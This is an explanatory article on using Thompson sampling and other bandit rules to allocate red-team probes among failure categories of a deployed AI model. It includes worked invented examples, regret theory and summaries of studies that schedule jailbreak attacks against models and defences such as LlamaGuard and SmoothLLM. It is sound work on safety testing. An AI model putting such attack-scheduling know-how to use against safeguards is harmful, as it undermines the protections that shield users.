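# Thompson Sampling for Dividing Red-Team Effort Among the Behaviours of a Deployed AI Model

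## The problem of dividing a red-team budget among behaviours

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it misbehave in order to find and fix its failures. A team that red-teams a model already in public use has many kinds of failure to look for, from leaked personal data to help with biological weapons. Its money, computing and staff time are limited, so testing for one kind of failure leaves less for the others. Thompson sampling is a rule for repeatedly choosing which kind to test for next as results come in. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials, where doctors had to learn which of two treatments worked while still treating patients. It is now part of the theory of bandit problems, which involve choosing repeatedly among options whose value is not known in advance.

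### What a red team does

The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military. According to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, forces on exercise assigned some of their own members to play the enemy, which during the Cold War meant the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers later adopted it. Its meaning has loosened since. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover much ordinary testing. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more concretely describes testers who are told what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy,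 to bring out the unwanted behaviour. The testers may be employees, outside experts, crowdworkers or volunteers.

A single test of this kind is called a probe. The tester sends the model an input, and a judge decides whether the model's output shows the harmful behaviour. If it does, the probe is a hit. The tester and judge can also be AI models. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system in which one model writes the inputs, a second is under test and a third judges the outputs. When the model under test is an agent that can use tools, it acts on mock files and mailboxes, and the judge also sees a record of its actions.

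A judge can be a person, a program that searches for phrases of refusal, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, or a general AI model with written instructions. They disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, ran eight automated judges over the same 1,040 outputs, half from each of two models. The measured share of harmful outputs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, where a human annotator had found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. (That annotator was a single person, so the human figures are a reference point and no more.)

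The pattern of a classifier's errors matters more for dividing a budget than their number. One of the classifiers had no category for misinformation. It missed 35 of the 48 outputs the annotator had marked harmful, and 23 of those 35 were answers to requests for misinformation. It also flagged refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. A team relying on this classifier would count too few hits in misinformation and too many in weapons, and would shift probes from misinformation to weapons.

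A behaviour category is a named kind of failure, and the team chooses which categories to list. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave separate sections of a June 2026 report to child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, election integrity and the malicious use of agents, among others. The twelve default categories in CART are quite different, and include prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads), permission creep (an agent taking more access than its task needs) and over-refusal (the model refusing harmless requests).

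Each category has a hit rate, θ, which is the probability that a probe in that category is a hit. A hit rate means little unless the team also states how it generates the probes. Zhang and colleagues tested one model on inputs written by each of seven different models in turn. The failure rate, averaged over seven judges, ranged from 12.7% with the least productive writer to 57.8% with the most productive. When the researchers sent stored test prompts unchanged, no judge found a failure rate above 5.5%. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the model fails for ordinary users, as Zhang and colleagues warn, because a search for weak spots over-represents them.

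### Why testing goes on after release

Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the gap between test sets, which usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which process billions a day. Suppose a model fails once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 similar queries has about one chance in a thousand of catching the failure, but at a billion queries a day, users would encounter it about a thousand times daily.

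The system also changes after release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists model updates, new tools and edited prompts as reasons a system that passed at deployment may fail later. It recommends turning every attack that a red team discovers into an automatic test that each new version must pass. These tests guard against known failures, but the team must still decide how to look for new ones. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) considers a team that re-evaluates an agent after every change to the model, its prompt or its policies. Each round has room for only a small part of the full set of tests, so the team must repeatedly decide how to divide a small budget.

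### The bandit problem

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay out at different, unknown rates. Each machine is an arm, and each payout is a reward. The gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played, not what the others would have paid. In red-teaming, the arms are behaviour categories, a round is one probe, and the simplest reward is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. In the usual applications, a reward is a desired outcome, such as a click on an advertisement or a patient's recovery, whereas a red team earns its reward when the model fails.

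A red team must balance exploitation, which means playing the arm that has produced the best results so far, against exploration, which means trying the others in case one of them is better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) treats this balance as the defining feature of bandit problems. A team that only exploits can settle on the first category that produces hits and never discover a more productive one, while pure exploration keeps using probes where the team already knows the answer.

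Regret measures the loss. It is the reward that the team would have expected from always playing the best arm, minus the expected reward of the arms it did play. If M is the mean reward of the best arm and m₁, m₂ and so on are the mean rewards of the arms chosen in each of T rounds, then

R(T) = M·T − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T).

If two categories have hit rates of 0.10 and 0.02, a team that sends 30 of its 100 probes to the second has a regret of 30 × 0.08, or 2.4 hits.

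An equal split that runs to the end has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, because a fixed share of probes goes to inferior arms. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyses a better plan, which is to try every arm equally often for a while and then commit to whichever did best. With a well-chosen trial period, its regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3). Methods that adjust their exploration as results arrive reduce this to about √T. Ignoring a slowly growing logarithm, a thousand times as many rounds multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by about 32.

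Thompson sampling is one of these adaptive methods. Before each probe, the team draws a random value for every arm from its current belief distribution for that arm, then probes the arm with the highest draw. CART already does this over its twelve categories. Its draw doesn't depend on what a probe costs, which in red-teaming can vary greatly between categories.

### An invented example

Suppose a team has 10,000 cost units to spend on four categories. Cost units cover everything a probe uses up, including staff time, as well as any harm to testers. A category's severity weight is how much the team values finding one failure in it, relative to the other categories. The numbers are invented, and the team would know only the last two columns in advance.

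| Category | Hit rate | Severity weight | Cost per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false reassurance | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B: leaked personal data | 0.02 | 10 | 1 |
| C: encouragement of self-harm | 0.005 | 100 | 2 |
| D: hazardous biological help | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 10 |

The obvious plan is to give each category 2,500 units.

| Category | Probes | Expected hits | Severity × hit rate | The same per cost unit |
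|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 250 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 2,500 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 1,250 | about 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 250 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The team ends up with about 250 examples of false reassurance, far more than it needs to see the problem, and most likely none of hazardous biological help (D), the category it fears most. The chance that all 250 probes in D come back clean is about 88%, and a model that never gave such help would produce the same result.

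The best category depends on what the team is trying to maximise. A has the highest raw hit rate. When hits are weighted by severity, D is best, with ten times the value of A per probe. But a probe in D also costs ten times as much as one in A, so the two are equal per unit of cost. C is the best category by that measure. If every hit counts at its full severity weight, which is open to dispute, the equal split yields an expected 1,625 points of severity. Spending everything on C would yield 2,500, so the regret is 875 points, or about a third of the maximum.

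Giving every category the same number of probes lowers the expected total to about 1,286 points. The budget then covers 714 probes per category, 71% of the money goes to D, and the chance of finding nothing there is still 70%.

These calculations use hit rates that the team does not have. The team could estimate them after the equal split, but the estimates would be poor where they matter. Category C has roughly one chance in four of producing four hits or fewer, and with four hits its estimated value per unit would be 0.16, below B's true 0.20. The estimate for category D would be worse, because no possible result of its 250 probes gives a figure near the true 0.10. With no hits the estimate is zero, and with one hit it is 0.80, more than three times the true value of the best category.

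An equal split also wasted effort in recorded tests. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 trials of an airline customer-service agent on 70 tasks, weighting each failure from 1 to 5 by its consequences. With a budget of 50 trials, an equal split found 25% of the weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found. A version of Thompson sampling that also used known features of each task found 86%. The arms were individual tasks, and the agent failed many of them often, so the figures do not carry over directly to categories where failures are as rare as in D. The advantage of Thompson sampling also shrank as the budget grew. At 700 trials the equal split reached 81%, because by then it had found most of the recorded failures.

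An equal split is useful when the aim is to estimate the average failure rate across a set of tests. Spreading trials widely can then be the most accurate choice, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge. The reason to move probes around is to find serious failures, and a team with both aims will have to set aside trials for each.

The standard bandit problem also makes two assumptions that may not hold for a deployed model. The first is that the list of arms is fixed from the start. If the team in the example never thought to list encouragement of disordered eating, no rule for choosing among A, B, C and D will direct a probe at that behaviour.

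The other assumption is that rewards are stationary, meaning that the payoff probabilities do not change over time. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) makes this assumption in its basic case, where the success rates are unknown but "fixed over time", so the player can learn them by experiment. If the developers repair the leak in B halfway through the budget, the earlier hits stay in the record, and the algorithm keeps sending more probes to B than it now warrants. If an update makes D more dangerous, the algorithm can send too few probes there, because it still counts hundreds of clean results from the old model as evidence about the new one.

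## How Thompson sampling divides probes, step by step

For each behaviour category, the team keeps two numbers, α and β. Together they define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1, which here represents what the team believes about the category's hit rate θ. The density at θ is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every hit rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

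### The algorithm

The team gives every category a starting α and β, usually 1 and 1, and then repeats four steps.

1. Draw one random value of θ for each category from its Beta distribution.
2. Send a probe in the category with the highest draw.
3. Have the judge decide whether the output is a hit.
4. Add 1 to that category's α after a hit, or 1 to its β after a miss. Leave the other categories as they were.

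The fourth step updates the probed category's Beta distribution using Bayes' rule. A hit has probability θ, so it multiplies the density by θ, which raises the first exponent by 1. A miss has probability 1 − θ, so it raises the second exponent by 1. After h hits and m misses, a category that started at Beta(1, 1) has the posterior Beta(h + 1, m + 1).

The draw in step 1 is a plausible hit rate, not a simulated result of the next probe. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two. The chance of a simulated hit depends only on the distribution's mean, so a category with 5 probes would be treated the same as one with 1,000 probes and the same mean. A drawn hit rate also depends on the distribution's width, so it reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

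The probability that the rule chooses a category equals the probability that the category has the highest hit rate, given the results so far. Each set of draws is a guess at all the hit rates, drawn from the team's current beliefs. If those beliefs give D a 5% chance of having the highest hit rate, D's draw will be the highest 5% of the time, and the team will probe D that often.

Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms. The first has paid out 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have similar averages, but only the third could still be better than the first.

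### Several rounds with two categories

The first four rounds below use categories A (false reassurance, true hit rate 0.10) and D (hazardous biological help, true hit rate 0.0005) from the invented example, and ignore severity and cost for now. The draws and results are also invented, but the chance of choosing A is calculated from the two distributions.

| Round | Belief about A | Belief about D | Chance of choosing A | Draws (A, D) | Result |
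|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.62, 0.35 | A: miss |
| 2 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 33% | 0.21, 0.74 | D: miss |
| 3 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(1, 2) | 50% | 0.44, 0.30 | A: hit |
| 4 | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(1, 2) | 70% | 0.58, 0.17 | A: miss |

After one miss in A, the rule favours D, which has had no probes yet. One hit in A is enough to shift the odds back towards A.

If D has had 50 probes without a hit, its posterior is Beta(1, 51), and the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 − x)^51. For x = 0.10, A's true rate, that is 0.9^51, or about 0.5%. The chance of choosing D is slightly higher if A's rate is uncertain, because A's draws sometimes fall below 0.10. With 10 hits in 100 probes of A, it is about 0.9%.

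Each further miss in D multiplies the 0.5% by another 0.9. If the team already knows A's rate, D receives about 65 of the first 10,000 probes, and the chance that at least one of them is a hit is about 3%. This is the right allocation if the goal is to maximise raw hits, since D has the lower hit rate. A team that still wants to test D has to change what counts as a reward.

### From clinical trials to web advertising

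In 1933, Thompson asked how likely it is that one unknown success rate exceeds another, given a sample from each. Doctors could then assign patients to treatments according to that probability. The idea attracted little attention for decades, although researchers in other fields rediscovered it more than once.

In 2011 Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, called the rule "surprisingly unpopular" and suggested that a lack of theory might be why. They tested it on choosing advertisements at Yahoo, using real pages and advertisements but simulated clicks. Thompson sampling had a click-rate regret of 3.8%, against 4.1% for the best setting of an upper-confidence-bound rule and 32% for random choice. Always showing the advertisement with the highest estimated click rate gave 5.0%, so most of the gain over random choice came from using the estimates. Russo and colleagues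 report that companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn had used the method by 2017.

### What the theory guarantees

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a limit on how low regret can go. For rewards that are either hits or misses, the limit depends on a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

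which measures how quickly results generated at rate p build up evidence against rate q. Let θ* be the highest hit rate. As the number of probes T grows, a good rule must send a category with a lower rate θᵢ at least about ln T / KL(θᵢ, θ*) probes. Each of those probes loses θ* − θᵢ hits on average, so for large T

R(T) ≥ about ln T × Σ (θ* − θᵢ) / KL(θᵢ, θ*),

where the sum runs over all the inferior categories.

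For D compared with A, the divergence is about 0.102, so the minimum number of probes in D is about 9.8 × ln T. This minimum rises by about 23 each time the budget grows tenfold. Category B, with a rate of 0.02, needs about 45 more probes for the same increase in budget, because its rate is closer to A's and harder to distinguish.

The limit rests on several assumptions. Each arm's rewards must be independent and stationary, and their distribution must belong to a known family with one unknown parameter. Hits and misses at a fixed rate satisfy this. The arms must not all be equally good. The limit also covers only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the true rates are. This excludes "Always probe A", which has no regret if A is best, but whose regret grows in proportion to T if A is not.

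The limit also describes very long runs, so the inequality need not hold at any particular budget. This is why the formula can give 90 probes for D at T = 10,000 when the calculation above gave 65.

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first proof that the regret of Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically, though with a larger multiplier than the limit allows. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, then proved that the rule reaches the limit. For any small number ε above zero, its regret is at most

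(1 + ε) × (ln T + ln ln T) × Σ (θ* − θᵢ) / KL(θᵢ, θ*) + C,

where C depends on ε and the hit rates but not on T. They assume hit-or-miss rewards, fixed rates and a uniform prior for every arm.

The constant C matters a great deal when hits are rare. Kaufmann and colleagues give one of its components explicitly, and for D that component allows for about 440 million extra probes when ε = 0.1. This figure comes from the method of proof and does not describe what the rule does, but it means the theorem provides no useful guarantee about D for a team with 10,000 probes.

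The √T bound for adaptive methods avoids constants that depend on the hit rates. For Thompson sampling with K arms, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives it as order √(K T ln T). For four categories and 10,000 probes, this expression is about 607, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Probing A every time would yield only 1,000 hits, so this guarantee is also weak. At the budgets and hit rates of red-teaming, the evidence for Thompson sampling has to come from simulations and trials.

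The same text extends the algorithm to graded verdicts. If the judge scores an output between 0 and 1, the team flips a biased coin that comes up "hit" with probability equal to the score, then records the result as usual.

### Rival rules

Round-robin takes the categories in turn, which amounts to an equal split. Epsilon-greedy usually probes the category with the highest average so far, but with a small probability, ε, it picks a category at random. Upper-confidence-bound rules calculate, for each category, the highest hit rate that the results still make plausible, and probe the category where that figure is greatest. The best-known version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. After t probes in total, n of them in a given category, its figure for that category is

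average reward + √(2 ln t / n).

The rules treat D very differently. The table gives rough calculations for 10,000 probes divided between A and D alone. The calculations for epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling assume that the team already knows A's rate.

| Rule | Probes in D | Chance of at least one hit in D | Expected hits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 5,000 | 92% | 498 |
| UCB1 | about 880 | 36% | 88 |
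| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 500 | 22% | 50 |
| Thompson sampling | about 65 | 3% | 6.5 |

Thompson sampling loses the fewest hits but is the least likely to find a failure in D. A team mainly worried about D would want the reverse of the ranking by regret. This doesn't justify round-robin, which would use as many probes on a harmless category with a hit rate of 0.0005 as on D.

With ten times the budget, epsilon-greedy would lose ten times as many hits, because it never stops picking at random. Thompson sampling would lose about 8.7 in total. Auer and colleagues make epsilon-greedy's regret logarithmic by shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t. Their rule requires the team to supply a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms, which it seldom knows. The gap is 0.08 for the four categories of the invented example. With that value as the bound and the formula's scale factor set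 to 5, the first 3,125 probes would all be random. In Auer and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned version of the rule beat the upper-confidence-bound rules almost every time, but a badly tuned one deteriorated quickly.

UCB1 sends so many probes to D because it uses the same margin for error for every kind of reward between 0 and 1, even though results vary very little in a category that almost never produces a hit. Other upper-confidence-bound rules take this low variation into account, and some of them also reach the Lai–Robbins limit. Bayes-UCB, for instance, uses a high percentile of the same Beta posterior that Thompson sampling draws from.

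Simulations mostly favour Thompson sampling. Chapelle and Li compared it with an upper-confidence-bound rule tighter than UCB1. Thompson sampling had lower regret on 10 and 100 arms with reward rates near 0.5, and also when the best of ten arms gave a reward 10% of the time and the others 8%, which is closer to the rates in red-teaming. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it outperformed Bayes-UCB and other rules that reach the limit.

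Thompson sampling does not always do better than the alternatives. Russo and colleagues simulated a website recommending lists of items, each with about a 1 in 41 chance of attracting a user. With 1,000 items, Thompson sampling had a total regret of 72, against 1,223 for UCB1 and 115 for a version of UCB1 tuned to the problem. With 50 items, the tuned version had the lower regret, 160 against 183. They also warn against Thompson sampling when time is short. A team with fewer probes than categories does better to stay with the best category it has found than to keep trying new ones.

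### Starting from past results

A uniform prior makes a hit rate of 0.9 as plausible as one of 0.01. Most red teams know better, because they have tested earlier models or similar categories. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) turns such a record into a prior with a simple formula. If p is the past hit rate, then

α = κp + ε and β = κ(1 − p) + ε.

Here ε is a small smoothing constant, unrelated to the ε of epsilon-greedy. The arms in that study are 30 attack techniques rather than behaviour categories, and p is each technique's success rate on a separate set of 50 harmful requests. The study sets κ to 5 and ε to 1.

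The strength κ is the number of new probes that the past record counts for. A record of 1,000 probes weighs no more than five new ones if κ = 5, and about as much as 100 if κ = 100. The constant ε keeps α above zero when a category has no past hits, because a Beta distribution requires a positive α.

At low hit rates, ε = 1 distorts a weak prior. A category with a past rate of 0.10 gets Beta(1.5, 5.5) at κ = 5, with a mean of 0.21. A category with no past hits gets Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 0.14, which is higher than the true rate of every category in the invented example. Raising κ to 100 brings the means down to 0.108 and 0.010. A smaller ε also reduces the distortion, but it gives a category without past hits an α near zero, so nearly all its draws are near zero and the rule rarely selects it.

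A strong prior is slow to give way when the record is out of date. Suppose a category had no hits in the past, but a model update has raised its hit rate to 0.20, and 100 new probes produce 20 hits. With κ = 5 the posterior mean is 0.196. With κ = 1,000 it is 0.019, and the rule would go on neglecting a category that fails one time in five. A low κ is therefore sensible whenever the model, the judge or the way of writing probes has changed since the record was made. (Discounting old results during a campaign is a separate technique, for models that keep changing.)

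An accurate prior reduces regret. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms whose payoff rates came from Beta(1, 50), Beta(1, 100) and Beta(1, 200). Thompson sampling learned faster when it started from those distributions than from uniform ones. But an accurate prior can worsen the neglect of a rare and severe failure. If D starts at Beta(1, 100), the chance that its first draw exceeds 0.10 is about 1 in 38,000, so a rule that counts raw hits might never test D.

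### Batches and late verdicts

The algorithm as described waits for each verdict before choosing the next probe. Red teams often send probes in batches, and a human expert may need days to judge the outputs. Thompson sampling needs little change to handle batches and delays. The team makes a fresh set of draws for each probe in the batch, all from the current posteriors, and updates α and β when the verdicts arrive. This divides a batch of 100 roughly in proportion to each category's chance of being the best. UCB1 involves no randomness, so without new results it would send nearly the whole batch to one category.

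Chapelle and Li measured the effect of delay in a simulation with ten arms and a million rounds, in which new arms occasionally replaced old ones.

| Rounds between updates | Regret, upper-confidence-bound rule | Regret, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 10 | 25,662 | 9,049 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

Delaying results by ten rounds did not measurably raise Thompson sampling's regret, while a delay of 100 rounds raised it by about a quarter. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, regret was more than six times as high. That delay was as long as the average time between replacements, so results were often out of date when they arrived.

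*Budgeted Attack Scheduling* works with very small batches. For each harmful request, its Thompson sampler draws one sample from each attack's posterior, ranks the attacks by these samples, and tries up to five in that order until one succeeds. It updates the posteriors only after it finishes with the request.

Late verdicts can also bias the posteriors. A refusal is quick to judge, while a borderline answer about biology may have to wait for a specialist. If the team updates on each verdict as it comes in, the early verdicts will include too many misses, and the rule will send too few probes to a category whose possible hits are still under review. Counting unjudged outputs as misses has the same effect. The team can avoid both problems by updating a category only when all its verdicts from a batch are in.

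## What trials of bandit methods in red-teaming have found

Most published trials of bandit methods in red-teaming use attack techniques as the arms, not behaviour categories. The tester starts with a list of harmful requests, and the bandit chooses which technique to try on each. Once the tester has a technique that works, the others matter less. The same is not true of behaviour categories, because a team that has found a hundred examples of the model leaking personal data still doesn't know whether it encourages self-harm.

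### Learning against a fixed ranking

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, from October 2026, compares Thompson sampling with ranking the attacks by past success and never changing the ranking. Both methods had the same 30 fixed attacks, the same record of past results and up to five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. Thompson sampling also learned during the trial, so its results depended on the order of the requests. The researchers therefore ran it with five different orders and averaged the results.

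In one trial, researchers tested three models, then repeated the test on GPT-5.2 behind three defences. Backtranslation uses the model's response to work out the real request behind a disguised one. SmoothLLM runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the input and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a separate model that screens text for unsafe content.

| Model and defence | First attempt: fixed ranking | First attempt: Thompson | Within five: fixed ranking | Within five: Thompson |
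|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.0% | 86.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59.0% | 49.8% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 43.2% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Backtranslation | 12.0% | 25.4% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2, SmoothLLM | 27.0% | 26.2% | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2, LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 5.4% | 19.0% | 25.4% |

Learning from new results helps when the old ranking of attacks is out of date, but wastes some attempts when the ranking is right. The fixed ranking's first-attempt figure is just the success rate of its top attack. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro that attack worked 92% of the time, so trying anything else first was usually a mistake. On GPT-5.2 it worked only 36% of the time, and Thompson sampling's higher average means that some attack further down the list almost certainly worked better. The defences also changed which attacks worked. Under LlamaGuard, the attack that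 had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best.

The random draws made Thompson sampling less efficient. With the study's weak prior, an attack that had succeeded in 90% of past tests would start at Beta(5.5, 1.5), and one that had succeeded in 70% at Beta(4.5, 2.5). The weaker attack would get the higher draw about one time in four, and any of the 28 other attacks could also outdraw the stronger one. Thompson sampling also had few attempts in which to recover. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro it needed only about 1.2 attempts per request, or about 120 in all, an average of four per attack.

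After five attempts, most of the difference between the two methods is gone. On GPT-5.2, with no defence or with Backtranslation, Thompson sampling found a working attack sooner, but the final success rates were within a percentage point of each other. Thompson sampling finished ahead under SmoothLLM and LlamaGuard, though under LlamaGuard it was slightly behind after three attempts, at 17.6% against 19.0%.

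Some of these gaps are small for a test of this size. With 100 requests, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise, because both methods were tested on the same requests, but the 7-point gain on GPT-5.2 is still much weaker evidence than the 13-point gain under Backtranslation. The order of the requests also affected the results, which matters because a real red team runs its campaign once, in one order. Thompson sampling's five-attempt success varied by 2 to 8 points across the five orders, depending on the model and defence. Under SmoothLLM it varied by 8 points, about twice the average gain.

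Another scheduler in the study did better than Thompson sampling. It asked a language model to rank the attacks for each request, using descriptions of how they worked. Under Backtranslation, it reached 31.0% on first attempts without learning from new results and 39.0% when it learned from them. Knowing which attack suited which request helped more there than Thompson sampling's feedback. The ranking step used about 9,300 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per request, more than three times as many as the attacks themselves used in the version that learned, although most came from a cache.

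### Starting without a record

A team testing a new model may have no past results to rank by. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* simulated this by deleting the record, which turned the fixed ranking into a random order. On GPT-5.2, the fixed ranking's success fell by an average of 49 points across one, three and five attempts, while that of Thompson sampling, starting from uniform priors, fell by 9. The respective losses were about 40 and 5 points on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 26 and 4 on Gemma-4-26B.

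A random order that never learns is a weak baseline, so a more informative comparison is between Thompson sampling without the record and the fixed ranking with it. On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling succeeded on 40% of first attempts using only its own results, against 36% for the ranking. Within five attempts, however, the ranking was well ahead, at 77% against 64%, and on the other two models it led on first attempts as well, by 12 and 14 points. All the figures without a record are whole percentages, which suggests that each came from a single request order, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

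### How much the choice of rule matters

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared Thompson sampling with other bandit rules. The researchers built their system for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams attacked AI coding assistants and others defended them. The arms were seven attack strategies. In each simulation, the system first held 200 conversations with the target model, using the strategies in turn. A planner then chose the strategy for 200 more.

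| Target model | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | Upper confidence bound | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Adapting to results helped most on the Claude model, where Thompson sampling more than doubled the success rate of round-robin. Some strategy must have worked far more often than the average one, so there was a lot to gain from finding it. On LLaMA, most strategies worked at least 79% of the time, so no planner could add much. The differences among the three adaptive planners are mostly too small to interpret. Even Thompson sampling's 5-point lead over the upper-confidence-bound rule on Claude is about one standard error.

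The planners also depended on automated judges. The judge for malicious code was correct on 88% of the outputs it flagged, but it missed a quarter of all harmful outputs. Horal and colleagues preferred it to judges that missed fewer, because false alarms would have directed the planner toward weaknesses that did not exist.

In the airline-agent tests, a simple rule also did nearly as well as Thompson sampling when trials were few. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested an epsilon-greedy rule that multiplied each task's severity by its observed failure rate. With 50 trials, it found 82% of the severity-weighted failures, the same as Thompson sampling without task features, while Thompson sampling with task features found 86%. Most of the improvement over an equal split therefore came from using severity and results at all. With 300 trials, Thompson sampling found more than the epsilon-greedy rule,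 90% against 82%, because the epsilon-greedy rule kept making one choice in ten at random.

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, measured how much a bandit adds to a system that already writes good attacks. The arms were ten attack styles, each with its own trained prompt writer, and the bandit chose among them by epsilon-greedy or an upper-confidence-bound rule, not by Thompson sampling. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the epsilon-greedy bandit raised the first-attempt success rate from 38.5% to 50.9% with an untrained writer, but only from 55.8% to 58.7% with the trained writers. A team that improves the probes in its weakest categories may similarly gain less from its allocation rule.

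Red-Bandit also needed several attempts to outperform rival methods. On GPT-4o, its upper-confidence-bound version succeeded within ten attempts on 93.3% of requests, compared with 82.4% for the best rival method. On the first attempt, the figures were 29.8% and 48.2%. The evaluation searched the outputs for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success, even if it was useless or harmless.

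### High success with narrow coverage

Horal and colleagues chose the upper-confidence-bound rule for the competition because it gave better coverage of the strategies, even though Thompson sampling had done about as well. Against LLaMA, Thompson sampling sent 121 of its 200 conversations to one strategy and none to two others. One of those two had succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations under round-robin. Skipping it did not visibly lower the success rate, since other strategies worked about as well, but a team relying on that run would have had no new evidence about a serious weakness. Epsilon-greedy concentrated even more, sending 147 conversations to one strategy. The upper-confidence-bound rule used every strategy at least four times.

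A larger experiment shows the same conflict between success and coverage, and a way to control it. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, combined about 50,000 harmful requests with about 13,000 tactics collected from the internet. There were far too many combinations to keep a Beta distribution for each, so a small neural network estimated how likely a combination was to succeed and how uncertain that estimate was. In each of 10,000 trials, the system drew a score for each of 500 randomly chosen combinations and used the combination with the highest score. This is a form of Thompson sampling in which a result for one combination also changes the estimates for similar ones. The researchers also blocked any combination that had already succeeded.

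One parameter controlled how widely the scores varied, and therefore how much the system explored. The results below are for Llama-3-70B. Similarity is how alike the requests in successful attacks were on average, measured from numerical representations of their meaning. A similarity of 1 means the requests are identical.

| Method of choosing | Successes in 10,000 trials | Different requests among them | Average similarity |
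|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| Thompson sampling, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| Thompson sampling, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

With less exploration, the system had almost three times as many successes but found fewer different requests that worked, and those requests were more alike. A team that reports only a success rate would choose the last row, but one that wants examples for repairing the model might prefer the middle row, which beat random combination on both successes and different requests, with almost the same similarity. Zymet and colleagues found this pattern on all three models they tested. None of their measures counts how many kinds of harm a system has tested adequately, and a thousand different requests could all concern fraud.

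Like CART, RedTWIZ chooses among categories: after one planner picks an attack strategy, a second picks the kind of harmful content to seek. The ten categories are all kinds of malicious software or cyberattack, such as ransomware, phishing and spyware. Against LLaMA, round-robin over these categories succeeded 84% of the time, the upper-confidence-bound rule 85%, Thompson sampling 86.5% and epsilon-greedy 87.5%. Horal and colleagues adopted epsilon-greedy for the second planner, but chance alone could produce a 3.5-point spread in runs of this size.

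The planner had very little evidence for each choice. It kept separate results for each attack strategy, and five of the seven strategies used the categories, making 50 combinations of strategy and category, so a couple of hundred conversations left only a few for each. Against the same model, Thompson sampling spent 27% of its conversations on ransomware and 11% on worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), while epsilon-greedy spent 11% on ransomware and 24% on worms.

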